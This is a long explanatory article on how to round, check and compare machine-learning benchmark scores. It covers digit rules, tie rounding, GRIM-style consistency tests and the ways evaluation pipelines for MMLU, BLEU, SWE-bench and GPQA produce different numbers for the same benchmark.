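Experimental scientists have had digit rules for much longer. The Particle Data Group (PDG), which compiles the world's measurements of subatomic particles, rounds the error first and then gives the value the same precision. According to PDG's *Review of Particle Physics*, the number of digits depends on the first three digits of the error:

- from 100 to 354, keep two significant digits;
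- from 355 to 949, keep one;
- from 950 to 999, round up to 1000 and keep two.

Under the PDG rule, 0.827 ± 0.119 becomes 0.83 ± 0.12, and 0.827 ± 0.367 becomes 0.8 ± 0.4. The rule's cut-offs limit how much rounding changes the error. Always keeping one digit would shrink an error of 0.149 to 0.1, a loss of a third. With the cut-offs, the largest change is about 13%, when 0.355 becomes 0.4.

B's seed error of 0.324 starts with 324, so the rule gives 72.00 ± 0.32. The SD of 0.725 gives 72.0 ± 0.7, and the question-sampling error gives 72.0 ± 1.4.

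When a paper prints both standard errors, one of them has to set the number of decimals. STAR, a particle-physics collaboration, regularly faces this choice because physicists report statistical and systematic errors separately. Its *Significant digits for HepData table* tells members to apply the PDG rule to the smaller error. B's line would then read 72.00 ± 0.32 (seeds) ± 1.42 (questions).

The standards body ASTM International advises rounding a test result in steps of 0.05 to 0.5 times the repeatability SD, as Daisey (2024) explains in its magazine. The repeatability SD is the spread of results when the same laboratory repeats the test. If we treat B's SD of 0.72 as the repeatability SD, the step should be between 0.036 and 0.36 points. The only power of ten in that range is 0.1, so B gets one decimal.

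The PDG rule gives one more digit for B's mean than the relaxed version of Astier and Wolak's rule. Both are reasonable because they suit different tables. Astier and Wolak want the number of digits to convey the precision, perhaps without a standard error beside it, so every surplus digit misleads. PDG always prints the error next to the value, and a reader who sees 72.00 ± 0.32 won't take the last zero seriously. A results table can therefore include the second decimal if every cell has a plus-minus figure, but a table of bare scores shouldn't include it.

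Machine learning papers usually follow neither approach and print a fixed one or two decimals throughout a table. This keeps columns easy to scan but ignores large differences in noise. Among the seven image datasets of Tonoy and colleagues, the seed SD was 0.06 points on Caltech101 and 0.94 on UCF101. ASTM's range gives two decimals for the first and one for the second, but the paper prints two for both. PDG itself sometimes keeps two significant digits for a whole group of results from one fit, so uniformity can be a good reason to depart from a rule. For percentages on tests of several hundred to a few thousand questions, one decimal is a sensible default. Authors should print it everywhere, including final zeros, because "72" looks less exact than "72.0" in the same column.

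### When more digits help

Rounding also discards information that someone may need later. Rounding in steps of $u$ adds an error with a variance of about $u^2/12$. Printing B's mean to one decimal therefore leaves its standard error at 0.32, but printing it to the nearest whole point raises the standard error to 0.43, a third more.

The loss from rounding is largest for small numbers. CTSpedia's *Avoiding Insufficient or Excessive Precision*, a guide for medical researchers, notes that a relative risk printed as 0.1 could be anything from 0.05 to just under 0.15, a threefold range. Benchmark scores near 100% have the same problem, because the small error rate is what matters. If one method scores 99.8% on MNIST and another 99.9%, the second seems to halve the errors. But the first error rate could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.25% and the second from 0.05% to 0.15%, so the true reduction could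 be anything from none to fivefold. A score like 99.87% needs its second decimal, and the relaxed rule allows it on MNIST's 10,000 test images.

Meta-analyses, which pool results from many papers, also need enough digits, especially in the standard errors. A weighted average such as PDG's weights each result by one over its squared error. If B's developers print 0.3 instead of 0.324, B gets 17% too much weight. If they print 0.0, the weight is infinite and the result is unusable. Astier and Wolak found that almost 1% of the standard errors in their journal sample were printed as zero. They also cite work showing that coarsely rounded estimates can bias a meta-analysis.

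Readers also need enough decimals to check old results. With them, a reader can often work out how many questions a model answered correctly, or show that no whole number of correct answers fits the printed score. Baygin and colleagues found that whether this check is possible depends partly on the reporting precision.

PDG avoids the trade-off by rounding only its summary tables. Its detailed listings usually repeat each measurement exactly as the experiment published it. Machine-learning papers can do the same, with rounded scores in the main table and full values in an appendix or a data file.

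### Exact halves

Suppose a model answers 289 of 400 questions correctly. Its accuracy is exactly 72.25%, halfway between 72.2 and 72.3, so the printed score depends on the rounding convention. *Half-up* rounding, which most people learn at school, gives 72.3. *Half-to-even* rounding picks the neighbour whose last digit is even, which gives 72.2. The University of Sheffield's *Significant figures* explains that half-to-even is used because always rounding halves up raises the average of a set of data. ASTM's standard recommends half-to-even too.

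Exact halves are rare for most measurements but common on some benchmarks. On a test with 400 or 2,000 questions, half of all possible scores are ties at one decimal. Two papers whose models both answer 289 of 400 questions correctly (72.25%) can therefore print 72.2 and 72.3 if they round ties differently. On 1,000 questions there are no ties at one decimal, but one possible score in ten is a tie if the table uses whole points. The rounding convention changes a score by at most one unit in the last printed digit, so it matters only when a claim rests on that digit.

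Programs differ in how they round ties. According to Dickinson (2013), in *Document round half to even rule for floats*, Python 3's rounding function sends ties to the even digit, while Python 2.7's sent them away from zero. *Change in Python 3's "round" behavior*, a discussion on a Python mailing list, mentions that Excel rounds 2.5 to 3, where Python 3 gives 2. A contributor to *Trying to understand rounding*, a thread on the Python forum, explains that IEEE 754, the standard for computer arithmetic, makes half-to-even the default. Many older programs instead add a half and truncate because that was easier to implement, the contributor says, and they can't change now without breaking compatibility. A team that moves its scores from a Python script to a spreadsheet may switch conventions without noticing.

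A second complication is that computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. *Floating-Point Arithmetic*, a chapter of the Python tutorial, gives the example of 0.1, which is stored as a slightly larger number. A number that looks like a tie may therefore be stored as a value just above or below the halfway point. The standard example is 2.675, which Python rounds to 2.67 although half-up and half-to-even would both give 2.68. xtreak (2022), answering a bug report, quoted the documentation's statement that this is not a bug.

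For the 289 correct answers, Python 3 prints 72.2% or 0.723 depending on whether the author multiplied by 100 before rounding. The percentage 72.25 has an exact binary form, so Python treats it as a tie and rounds it to 72.2. The fraction 0.7225 has no exact binary form, and the nearest value the computer can store is larger by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, so Python rounds it up to 0.723.

The Python tutorial describes these storage errors as too small to matter for most work, and they affect rounded benchmark scores only at ties. Authors can avoid them by calculating from whole-number counts with exact arithmetic, using Python's `decimal` or `fractions` module. They can also state their rounding convention once in the paper.

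### Rounding once, at the end

A more common mistake is to round an already rounded number. Suppose a method's average over several datasets is 71.2451, which is 71.2 to one decimal. If a paper prints 71.25 and a later paper rounds that to one decimal with half-up rounding, it becomes 71.3. Half-to-even rounding gives 71.2 here, but it turns 71.3451 into 71.35 and then 71.4, when the right answer is 71.3. If the discarded digits are spread evenly, rounding to two decimals and then to one gives the wrong result for about one score in twenty under either convention. The errors are always upwards with half-up rounding but go in both directions with half-to-even.

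Someone who has only the printed 71.25 cannot tell which way to round it to one decimal, since the original could have been anything from 71.245 to 71.255. In the Sheffield guide's example of how lost digits matter, 2.145 rounds to 2.14 under half-to-even, but 2.1451 rounds to 2.15. It is safest to copy the score with both decimals. An exception is a test with a known number of questions. A 71.25 on 400 questions must be 285 correct answers, so the score is exactly halfway between 71.2 and 71.3.

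Rounding too soon distorts averages in the same way. If B's developers rounded each of the five runs to whole points, they would have 71, 73, 72, 73 and 72, which give a mean of 72.2 instead of 72.0 and an SD of 0.84 instead of 0.72. They should calculate both from the unrounded scores and round only the results.

The difference between two rounded scores is less reliable than either score. Each score rounded to one decimal can be off by 0.05, so the difference can be off by nearly 0.1, one unit of the last digit. Scores of 71.249 and 71.251 print as 71.2 and 71.3, which looks like a gain of 0.1 when the true gap is 0.002. Scores of 71.151 and 71.249 both print as 71.2, although they are almost 0.1 apart. If one paper rounds and the other *truncates* (cuts off the remaining digits), the error can be nearly one and a half units.

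Authors should calculate gains from unrounded scores. The printed gain will then sometimes disagree with the printed scores, such as a gain of 0.0 beside scores of 71.2 and 71.3. Careful readers will take this for a mistake unless a short note under the table explains it, such as "gains calculated before rounding".

### Matching an older table with fewer digits

An extra decimal can create a lead that doesn't exist. Suppose an older table gives A's score as 71, and B's developers add their own score of 71.4. The table now shows B ahead, even though A's unrounded score could be almost 71.5.

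1. Work out which scores the older number could stand for. If its authors rounded, 71 means 70.5 to 71.5. If they may have truncated, the upper end is just under 72. *mlscorecheck* (2023), a software package that tests whether reported scores are possible, assumes truncation and allows a whole unit of the last digit as uncertainty.
2. Round the new score once, from the raw counts, to the older table's last digit. B's 3,600 out of 5,000 becomes 72.
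3. Leave the older score as it is. Writing 71.0 to make the column look even would suggest that somebody measured the tenths.
4. Compare at the coarser precision. B's 72 is ahead of A's 71. Since B's mean is exactly 72.00, the lead is between 0.5 and 1.5 points if the older authors rounded, and could be close to zero if they truncated. With 71.4, both scores would print as 71, and B's developers would have no basis for claiming a lead.
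5. If the table also contains baselines with one decimal, keep their decimals and B's in the main column, and make only the comparison with the older score at whole points. One coarse entry shouldn't take a digit away from ten others.
6. Publish each run's number of correct answers in an appendix or a data file.

The last step is the most useful because it lets later authors round the scores to whatever precision their tables need, and counts take up almost no space. For metrics other than accuracy, the number of correct answers isn't enough. Baygin and colleagues ask authors to release either the confusion matrix, which gives the number of right and wrong answers for each class, or a file of the model's individual predictions. They also ask authors to state the precision of every reported value. For B, one note under the table is enough: "Scores rounded once from raw counts, halves to even;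 averages and gains calculated before rounding."

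## Checking printed scores for impossible values

Most papers print percentages without the counts behind them, but a reader can still check whether a percentage is possible. When each answer on a test is marked right or wrong, every score comes from a whole number of correct answers. If no whole number gives the printed percentage after rounding, either the percentage or the description of the test is wrong.

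### The GRIM test

The idea comes from psychology, where people often answer with whole numbers, such as a rating from 1 to 5. The total is then a whole number, so the mean of $n$ answers must be a multiple of $1/n$ before rounding. For example, ten people cannot produce a share of 17%. Brown and Heathers used this to create a check called GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means). They found 71 psychology papers that they could test this way, and 36 had at least one impossible mean, according to Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) in *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*.

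For a benchmark, write the score as a proportion $p$ with $D$ decimals, and let $N$ be the number of answers behind it. With ordinary rounding, the number of correct answers must lie in

$$\left[\left(p-\tfrac12\cdot 10^{-D}\right)N,\ \left(p+\tfrac12\cdot 10^{-D}\right)N\right).$$

The score is possible only if this interval contains a whole number. The interval excludes its upper end because a value exactly there would round up to the next printed score.

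Suppose a paper reports 45.2% on a 30-problem mathematics test. A single run can't produce that score, because 13 correct answers give 43.3% and 14 give 46.7%. An average over enough equally weighted runs could be 45.2%.

| Runs | Answers | Correct answers needed for 45.2% | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 13.545 to 13.575 | no |
| 2 | 60 | 27.09 to 27.15 | no |
| 3 | 90 | 40.635 to 40.725 | no |
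| 4 | 120 | 54.18 to 54.30 | no |
| 5 | 150 | 67.725 to 67.875 | no |
| 6 | 180 | 81.27 to 81.45 | no |
| 7 | 210 | 94.815 to 95.025 | yes, 95 |

On a 30-question benchmark, an average of 45.2% requires at least seven runs, with 95 correct answers out of 210. Nine and eleven runs also work, but ten do not, because 135 out of 300 is 45.0% and 136 is 45.3%. If the paper reports an average over three, five or ten runs, its 45.2% needs another explanation.

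The check catches a smaller share of misprints as the number of answers grows. There are 1,001 one-decimal percentages from 0.0 to 100.0, and a single run on 30 problems can produce only 31 of them, so the check would catch about 97% of random misprints. For an average over ten runs, it would catch 70%. On a 500-question test such as SWE-bench Verified, it would catch half, because a single run's score always has an even last digit. Once the number of questions times the number of runs reaches 1,000, every one-decimal score is possible and the check can't catch any misprints.

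Method A's 71.3% on 1,000 questions therefore passes the check, but so would any other one-decimal score, so passing is no evidence that it is correct. With two decimals, the check can rule out some scores on benchmarks with fewer than 10,000 questions. If A's paper had printed 71.34%, that score could not have come from a single run on 1,000 questions.

A related test, GRIMMER, checks standard deviations. Suppose a paper reports 45.6 ± 2.5 for three runs on the 30 problems. The mean is possible, and must be 41 correct answers out of 90. The smallest possible spread comes from runs with 13, 14 and 14 correct answers, which have a sample SD of 1.9 points. The next smallest comes from 13, 13 and 15, with an SD of 3.8, so 2.5 can't be the sample SD. It can't be the population SD either, because the two smallest possible values are 1.6 and 3.1, or the standard error, because the three smallest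 are 1.1, 2.2 and 2.9.

### Innocent explanations

A failed check only shows that the score doesn't fit the reader's assumptions about how it was calculated. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) lists five assumptions: the outcomes are whole numbers, the score is their plain mean, and the reader knows the sample size, the number of decimals and the rounding rule. Benchmark scores can break any of these. Every score in the next table is impossible for a single run on 30 problems with right-or-wrong marking and ordinary rounding, yet each has a harmless explanation.

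| Printed score | Possible explanation | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 45.2% | average over runs | 95 of 210, in seven runs |
| 45.2% | average over two subsets with equal weight | 3 of 9 (33.3%) and 12 of 21 (57.1%) |
| 46.4% | two problems dropped | 13 of 28 |
| 48.3% | partial credit | 14.5 of 30 |
| 66.6% | digits cut off instead of rounded | 20 of 30 is 66.67% |

In the second row, the model solved 15 of the 30 problems, so a paper that pooled the problems would print 50.0%.

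Some of these explanations are easy to rule out for a score of 45.2%. Dropped problems can't explain it, because no test with fewer than 31 questions can give that score. One extra problem could, since 14 out of 31 is 45.16%. Half and quarter marks don't give 45.2% (13.5 points is 45.0% and 13.75 is 45.8%), and neither does cutting off digits instead of rounding. That leaves an average, an extra problem, a finer marking scale or a mistake.

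A well-known dispute in psychology was about how many values had been averaged to get each mean. A critic applied GRIM to studies in which men rated the attractiveness of women's odours, and several means looked impossible. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings of the same odour, such as its pleasantness and sexiness, so the right divisor was two or three times the number of participants. With that divisor, some of the impossible means became possible. The equivalent mistake for a benchmark is to divide by the number of questions when each question has several parts.

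Missing trailing zeros can also mislead. In the commentary's example, a mean from 16 people can be 3.4 to one decimal, but it can't be 3.40. A reader who sees "3.4" in a column of two-decimal numbers can't tell whether the software dropped a zero. The same ambiguity affects the sensitivity of 0.833 in Baygin and colleagues, because 25 correct answers out of 30 give 0.833 but not 0.8330.

Scores can also narrowly fail this check. A trial of relaxation for cancer patients reported means of 5.67 and 5.77 on a whole-number scale, with 40 people in each group. The nearest possible totals, 227 and 231, give means of exactly 5.675 and 5.775, which normally round to 5.68 and 5.78. Cutting off the last digit would produce both printed means, so the failure alone is weak evidence of a problem. The journal later retracted the article after concerns about its data and p-values. The commentary calls such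 cases borderline failures and advises looking for other anomalies before drawing conclusions.

It also recommends conditional wording. For the mathematics test, this would be "45.2% is impossible if it is one run on all 30 problems, each marked right or wrong". The authors can then respond to a specific claim, perhaps by explaining that they averaged seven runs.

### Several metrics from one confusion matrix

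Large tests escape GRIM, but papers on *binary classification*, where the model sorts items into positive and negative, often print several metrics calculated from one confusion matrix. *Sensitivity* is the share of positive items that the model labels positive, and *specificity* is the share of negative items that it labels negative. If a fraction $\pi$ of the items is positive,

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi) \times \text{specificity}.$$

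In binary classification, accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by class size, so it must lie between them. Checking this requires no counts. Baygin and colleagues give the example of a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.95, which no test set can produce.

A reader who knows the number of positive and negative items can run a stricter test. Fazekas and Kovács (2023) describe it in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, and their package *mlscorecheck* runs it. Only the true positives (TP) and true negatives (TN) are then unknown, and the test searches for a pair of whole numbers for them that reproduces every printed score within its rounding.

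Suppose a test set has 100 positive and 900 negative items, and a paper prints 80.0% sensitivity, 90.0% specificity and 88.0% accuracy. Each number is possible by itself, and the accuracy lies between the other two, but the three can't all be right. The sensitivity and specificity imply 80 + 810 = 890 correct items out of 1,000, which is 89.0% accuracy.

1. Sensitivity between 79.95% and 80.05% of 100 items allows only TP = 80.
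2. Specificity between 89.95% and 90.05% of 900 items allows only TN = 810.
3. Accuracy between 87.95% and 88.05% of 1,000 items requires 880 correct answers, so with TP = 80 it needs TN = 800.

No value of TN satisfies both of the last two conditions, so the three scores can't come from one evaluation of this test set. An accuracy of 89.0% would have been consistent with the other two scores.

The package goes through the possible counts for the smaller class only, because trying every pair of counts would be slow on large data. For each count, it calculates which counts for the other class each metric allows and checks whether those ranges share a whole number. This makes it usable on test sets with millions of items, and it works with 20 metrics.

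As with GRIM, more decimals make the test stricter. Baygin and colleagues found nine pairs compatible with 0.80, 0.90 and 0.89 on this test set, but only one when the same scores had four decimals.

Averages need a different test. In cross-validation, researchers often calculate each metric on every fold and print the averages, which need not obey the formula above. In an example by Baygin and colleagues, five folds had 20% positive items, but their averaged scores implied 21.3%. *mlscorecheck* found the scores inconsistent when they were entered as results from one pooled test set, and consistent when they were entered as fold averages. For averages, the package searches all folds at once for whole-number counts that could produce the scores, which it can do only for accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and the mean of the last two. Fazekas and Kovács stress that their tests, unlike statistical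 tests, give no false alarms by chance. But a mismatch shows only that the scores don't fit the experiment as the reader understands it, so the scores may still be right if the reader has misunderstood the experiment.

### What the checks have found

That was largely the case in retinal vessel segmentation, where programs mark the blood vessels in photographs of the eye. Most papers use the same 20 test images from the DRIVE dataset, but their scores may not be comparable. Each photograph shows the eye as a disc inside a rectangle, and about 30% of the pixels lie outside the disc. Those pixels are obviously not vessels, so counting them raises accuracy and specificity, and most papers don't say whether they counted them. A program with 95.0% accuracy inside the disc would have about 96.5% over the whole rectangle.

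*A new baseline for retinal vessel segmentation* (2021) tested the scores from about 100 papers under both assumptions. Around 30% of the scores fitted neither. Each of the others fitted exactly one, which showed which pixels had been counted. The papers' rankings had mixed the two kinds of score, but the test made it possible to convert the whole-image scores and produce a corrected ranking.

Fazekas and Kovács applied the method to published scores for predicting premature birth from electrical signals of the uterus. The usual dataset has 38 positive and 262 negative records. One paper reported an accuracy of 0.9447, a sensitivity of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733 from five-fold cross-validation. Solving the accuracy formula for $\pi$ gives about 48% positive records, but the real share is 13%. The full test covered all 918 ways of dividing the records into five folds, and none could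 produce the scores.

The paper mentioned adding artificial positive records, which brought the positives to 244. With 262 negatives, 48% of the records were positive, and the test found counts that fit all three scores. The paper had probably created the artificial records before dividing the data, which would have put records very similar to the training records in its test folds. An earlier study co-authored by Kovács had already reached this diagnosis for 11 papers by rebuilding their methods, which took far more work than the test.

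A smaller check covered ten highly cited papers on classifying skin lesions. Three were unsuitable for testing and two passed. Three had a few inconsistent results, which might be typing errors. The last two had more serious problems. One reported accuracies higher than both sensitivity and specificity, and Fazekas and Kovács could not explain its scores with any reinterpretation they tried. The other had averaged its metrics over both classes in an unusual way that made "sensitivity" equal to accuracy. This explained its scores, but its sensitivity can't be compared with that of other papers.

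The best-known audit of this kind concerns software defect prediction, where a model predicts which parts of a program contain bugs. Shepperd and colleagues examined 49 papers containing 2,456 results and found demonstrable errors in 22 of the papers. Sixteen had inconsistent confusion matrices, seven had run many significance tests without correcting for their number, and one paper had both problems. Of the individual results, 715 could not be checked because too little information was reported, and 262 of the remaining 1,741 (15%) were inconsistent.

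The sixteen papers are probably not all mistaken. The audit used an older tool that doesn't account for averaging over folds, an omission that Fazekas and Kovács say can cause false alarms. But the audit allowed differences of up to 0.05 in recalculated metrics, more than most rounding would cause. Some errors may also have gone unnoticed, because 14 of the 49 papers reported too little for any check of their matrices. The papers were a convenience sample from one field, so the "45% of papers" that people quote from the audit shouldn't be applied to machine learning as a whole.

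*An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, a follow-up by Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), found 427 issues in 101 newer papers and only one paper without any. It looked at nine matters of design and reporting, including missing links to code and articles behind paywalls, but did not recheck the confusion matrices, so these figures don't show that arithmetic got worse.

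Comparing a paper with its own code and data can show why numbers disagree. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) used a program that writes scripts to regenerate published tables. It found 20 mismatches in 13 papers, or 57% of the papers it studied. Five came from copying numbers by hand, four from wrong rounding and two from errors in the released material. The researchers reported the 16 that were not rounding errors, and the papers' authors confirmed 14.

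Software can also look for contradictions in a paper without access to its code. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), a language model checked published AI papers and found one that gave 500 optimization steps in the text and 1,000 in a table. Its false alarms typically came from unusual notation or misread characters in the PDF. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) guards against misreading by having two models from different companies extract the numbers separately and setting aside any statement that only one of them found. Ordinary code then does the arithmetic, such as adding up a row and comparing it with the printed total.

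## When the same benchmark name means different measurements

Even if A's 71.3% is exactly what its developers measured, B's developers can fairly compare their 72.0% with it only if both teams measured the same thing. A shared benchmark name doesn't guarantee that. The name usually refers to a set of questions, but the score also depends on how each team turned those questions into prompts, ran the model, extracted its answers and averaged the results.

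Outsiders often can't find out what those choices were. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, looked for nine settings in each of eight cybersecurity benchmarks and could not reproduce 44 of the 72 from the documentation alone. They also scored ten models under the benchmarks' original rules and again under rules made as consistent as possible. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark.

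### Ten things to check

Two scores can share a column if the following items agree.

| Item | What must agree | How two teams can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Data version and split | the release of the questions and answers, and the part used for scoring | one team downloads a corrected release |
| Questions dropped | which questions the score leaves out | one team skips tasks that crash on its machines |
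| Preprocessing | changes to the text or images before scoring | one team converts everything to lower case |
| Metric code and averaging | the formula, its parameters and the unit of averaging | one team averages over subjects, the other over questions |
| Prompt and number of examples | the wording, and any worked examples in the prompt | one team includes five examples, the other none |
| Answer extraction | the rule that turns a response into an answer | one program accepts only "B", the other also "The answer is B" |
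| Sampling settings | temperature, length limit, stopping rule | one team cuts responses off earlier |
| Attempts allowed | one answer, best of several or a majority vote | one team counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds |
| Tools | code execution, search and, for agents, the harness | one model can run programs, the other can't |
| Compute and time limits | memory, processors, time per task, the service running the model | one team's machines stop a task that needs extra memory |

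A mismatch matters if it could move a score by about as much as the gap between the methods. B leads A by only 0.7 points, so the mismatch in almost any row of the table could account for the lead.

### Data versions and dropped questions

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, measured several of these effects by changing one setting at a time. They tested reasoning models of four sizes on two years of AIME, each with 30 competition problems, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Each model answered every question 64 times, and its score was the average.

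Online copies of AIME differ in how they handle the figures in the problems. Some include every figure as drawing code, some leave out figures that the solution doesn't need, and one has no figures. Switching copies changed a model's score by up to 3.9 points, while repeating the evaluation with identical settings changed it by at most 1.4. Models usually did better when the copy included all the figures.

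Benchmark owners also correct their questions. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, lists the old and new versions of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath as separate tests on its *Included benchmarks* page. SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, may need the same treatment. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken, for instance because their tests reject correct solutions. If the maintainers repair or remove those tasks, new scores won't be comparable with old ones.

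Teams sometimes leave out questions that they can't run. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports a score of 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, but the score covers only 477 of them because the other 23 would not run on the company's infrastructure. The score on all 500 would be 52.1% if those 23 counted as failures and 56.7% if they counted as successes. When a team drops $d$ of $N$ questions, the possible scores on the full set span a range of width $d/N$, which here is 4.6 points. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* also reports results on a fixed set of 477 tasks.

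The likely effect is much smaller than that range. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch scores 484 of the tasks, while Anthropic used 489 for one model and all 500 for later ones. One small OpenAI model scored 59.9% on the full set, and would have scored 59.8% without the 16 tasks Epoch excludes. Other models had solved 11 of those 16 at least once, so the excluded tasks are not unusually hard. When a lead is narrow, though, the full range still needs to be calculated. If A's evaluators had dropped ten questions and reported 71.3% on the other 990, A would have answered 706 correctly, and its score on all 1,000 could be anything from 70.6% to 71.6%.

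Scoring programs can also drop *answers*. On one task in the cybersecurity audit, the program ignored any response it couldn't parse. It could parse 2 of Gemma-4's 1,000 responses, and both were correct, so the model's official score was 100.0%. Dividing by all 1,000 questions instead gives 0.2%.

### BLEU and the code behind a metric

Researchers in machine translation had this problem years before it appeared in language-model benchmarks. Their standard metric, BLEU, counts how many of a translation's words and short word sequences also occur in a human reference translation, and gives a score from 0 to 100. Before counting, a program has to split both texts into words. This step, called *tokenization*, has no single correct form. A program can treat "rich-text" as one word or two, for example.

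Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored one translation system's output after four kinds of processing, for each of twelve language directions. The next table shows two of those directions.

| Processing of the system's output and the reference | German to English | English to Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| A common tokenizer, run by the researcher | 31.2 | 22.2 |
| The same, with compound words split | 31.7 | 22.6 |
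| The same tokenizer, with rare words replaced by a placeholder | 31.4 | 25.4 |
| The official script of the field's annual contest | 33.0 | 22.0 |

The translations are identical in every row. Without the placeholder version, which Post included as a plausible mistake, the German-to-English scores differ by 1.8 points, and the average difference over the twelve directions is about 1.0. Post notes that gains reported for new methods are often smaller than this. A fixed correction would not help, because the official script gives the highest score for German to English and the lowest for English to Finnish.

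Other choices have effects at least as large. Ignoring capitalization adds another 1.2 points to the official German-to-English score. Adding a second reference translation raises the same system's English-to-Finnish score from 22.0 to 25.3. Post tried to work out which configuration seven influential papers had used and could not tell for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer.

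His remedy was SacreBLEU, a program that takes unprocessed translations, downloads the reference itself, applies the contest's tokenization and prints the score with a short line of codes for the settings. One such line records a case-sensitive English-to-German score on the 2014 contest's test set, with one reference, exponential smoothing (a rule for word sequences that never match), tokenization "13a" and program version 1.2.10. Two scores with the same line are comparable. The line also distinguishes two releases of that test set, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, which many researchers hadn't realized were different.

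Post took sentence parsing as the model for this. Parsing researchers had compared scores safely for decades because they all used the same scoring script, with a file that specified how to handle every doubtful case.

### Three ways to score MMLU

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on MMLU there than in the LLaMA paper. Hugging Face investigated, and its *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports that three widely used programs gave different MMLU scores, even though the benchmark's format of 57 subjects and four options per question seems to leave little room for interpretation.

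The programs used the same questions and put five worked examples in each prompt. Their prompts differed slightly, such as in whether the word "Choices" came before the options. The programs differed more in what they counted as the model's answer. Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and each program used those probabilities differently.

- The *original implementation*, by the team that created MMLU, compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest. A model could earn the point even if the word it was most likely to write next was something else entirely, such as "Zygote".
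- *HELM*, Stanford University's evaluation suite, took the most probable token out of the whole vocabulary. If that was "Zygote", the model got no point.
- The *EleutherAI harness*, which the leaderboard used, calculated the probability of each complete answer, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch", by adding the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. The most probable of the four answers counted as the model's choice.

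Hugging Face ran eight models through all three. The scores are percentages, with each model's rank in brackets.

| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 (1) | 63.7 (1) | 48.8 (2) |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 (2) | 58.3 (2) | 45.7 (3) |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 (3) | 57.1 (3) | 52.7 (1) |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 (4) | 47.1 (4) | 37.7 (4) |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 (5) | 33.9 (5) | 34.2 (6) |
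| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 (6) | 27.5 (7) | 34.0 (7) |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 (7) | 25.6 (8) | 33.3 (8) |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 (8) | 27.8 (6) | 35.0 (5) |

Falcon-40B leads only under the EleutherAI harness, where it is 3.9 points ahead of LLaMA-65B. Under the original code it is 7.8 points behind. As with BLEU, no constant converts one set of scores into another, since the harness lowers LLaMA-65B's score by 14.8 points and raises Falcon-7B's by 9.6. The weakest models score close to 25%, the level of guessing, when they have to choose a letter. They may assign a higher probability to the right answer's text without being able to connect it to its letter, which would explain why scoring the full text helps them.

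The harness's maintainers rewrote their MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face began to recalculate the leaderboard, but evaluation packages can still give different scores for the same benchmark. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran one model through three current packages with the same nominal settings and 300 questions per benchmark. Its scores differed by 21.7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and by 22.7 on BBQ, a test of social bias. Again, each package scored something different. For instance, one compared the probabilities of the full answers, and another compared the probabilities of the answer letters.

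There is also no best method to standardize on, because different models score higher with different methods. On one benchmark in the cybersecurity audit, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% when the program compared probabilities and 45.7% when the model had to write its answer. With the same two methods, Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%.

### Prompts, extraction and sampling settings

Prompt effects range from negligible to large. Zhu and colleagues found that moving the instruction from after the question to before it changed AIME scores by less than 2 points, hardly more than rerunning the test did. Reordering the answer options on GPQA Diamond usually changed scores by more than 5 points. The official dataset doesn't fix that order, and some evaluation programs always put the correct answer first. Models consistently scored highest with the correct answer there, so a program's default can raise every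 score it produces.

A scoring program may also miss a right answer because of the form it is written in. Programs often look for the answer with a *regular expression*, a search pattern for text. OpenAI instead used a second model to extract the answers, which changed GPT‑4.1's score on GPQA Diamond by less than a point but raised the older GPT‑4o's from about 46% to 54%. OpenAI's results table lists 66.3% for GPT‑4.1 and 46.0% for GPT‑4o, which is apparently the regular-expression score. If a second model had extracted the answers for both, GPT‑4.1's lead would be about 12 points instead of 20.

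Changing the judge has a similar effect on open-ended tasks. On MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model keeps following instructions through a long conversation, GPT‑4.1 led GPT‑4o by 10.5 points with the default judge and by 6.3 with a newer one.

Sampling settings can break an evaluation. One benchmark in the cybersecurity audit limited answers to five tokens, but the service that ran GPT‑5.4 accepted no limit below 16, so every request failed. The scoring program then searched the error messages for answer letters and found enough by accident to give the model a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16, the model scored 81.4%. Another benchmark's paper specified a temperature of 1.0, but its published code in effect always chose the most probable token. One model's scores differed by 40 points between the two settings.

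### Attempts, tools and agent harnesses

A model allowed several attempts will score higher than one allowed a single attempt, as the SWE-bench agent did when one success in five attempts was enough. Google used a milder version of this when it announced Gemini Ultra. Mai and Liang point out in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that the model's 90.04% on MMLU came from sampling many worked answers and taking the majority choice when enough of them agreed. Google compared this with GPT-4's score of 86.4% under the ordinary procedure, which gives the model five examples. Under that procedure, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, lower than GPT-4.

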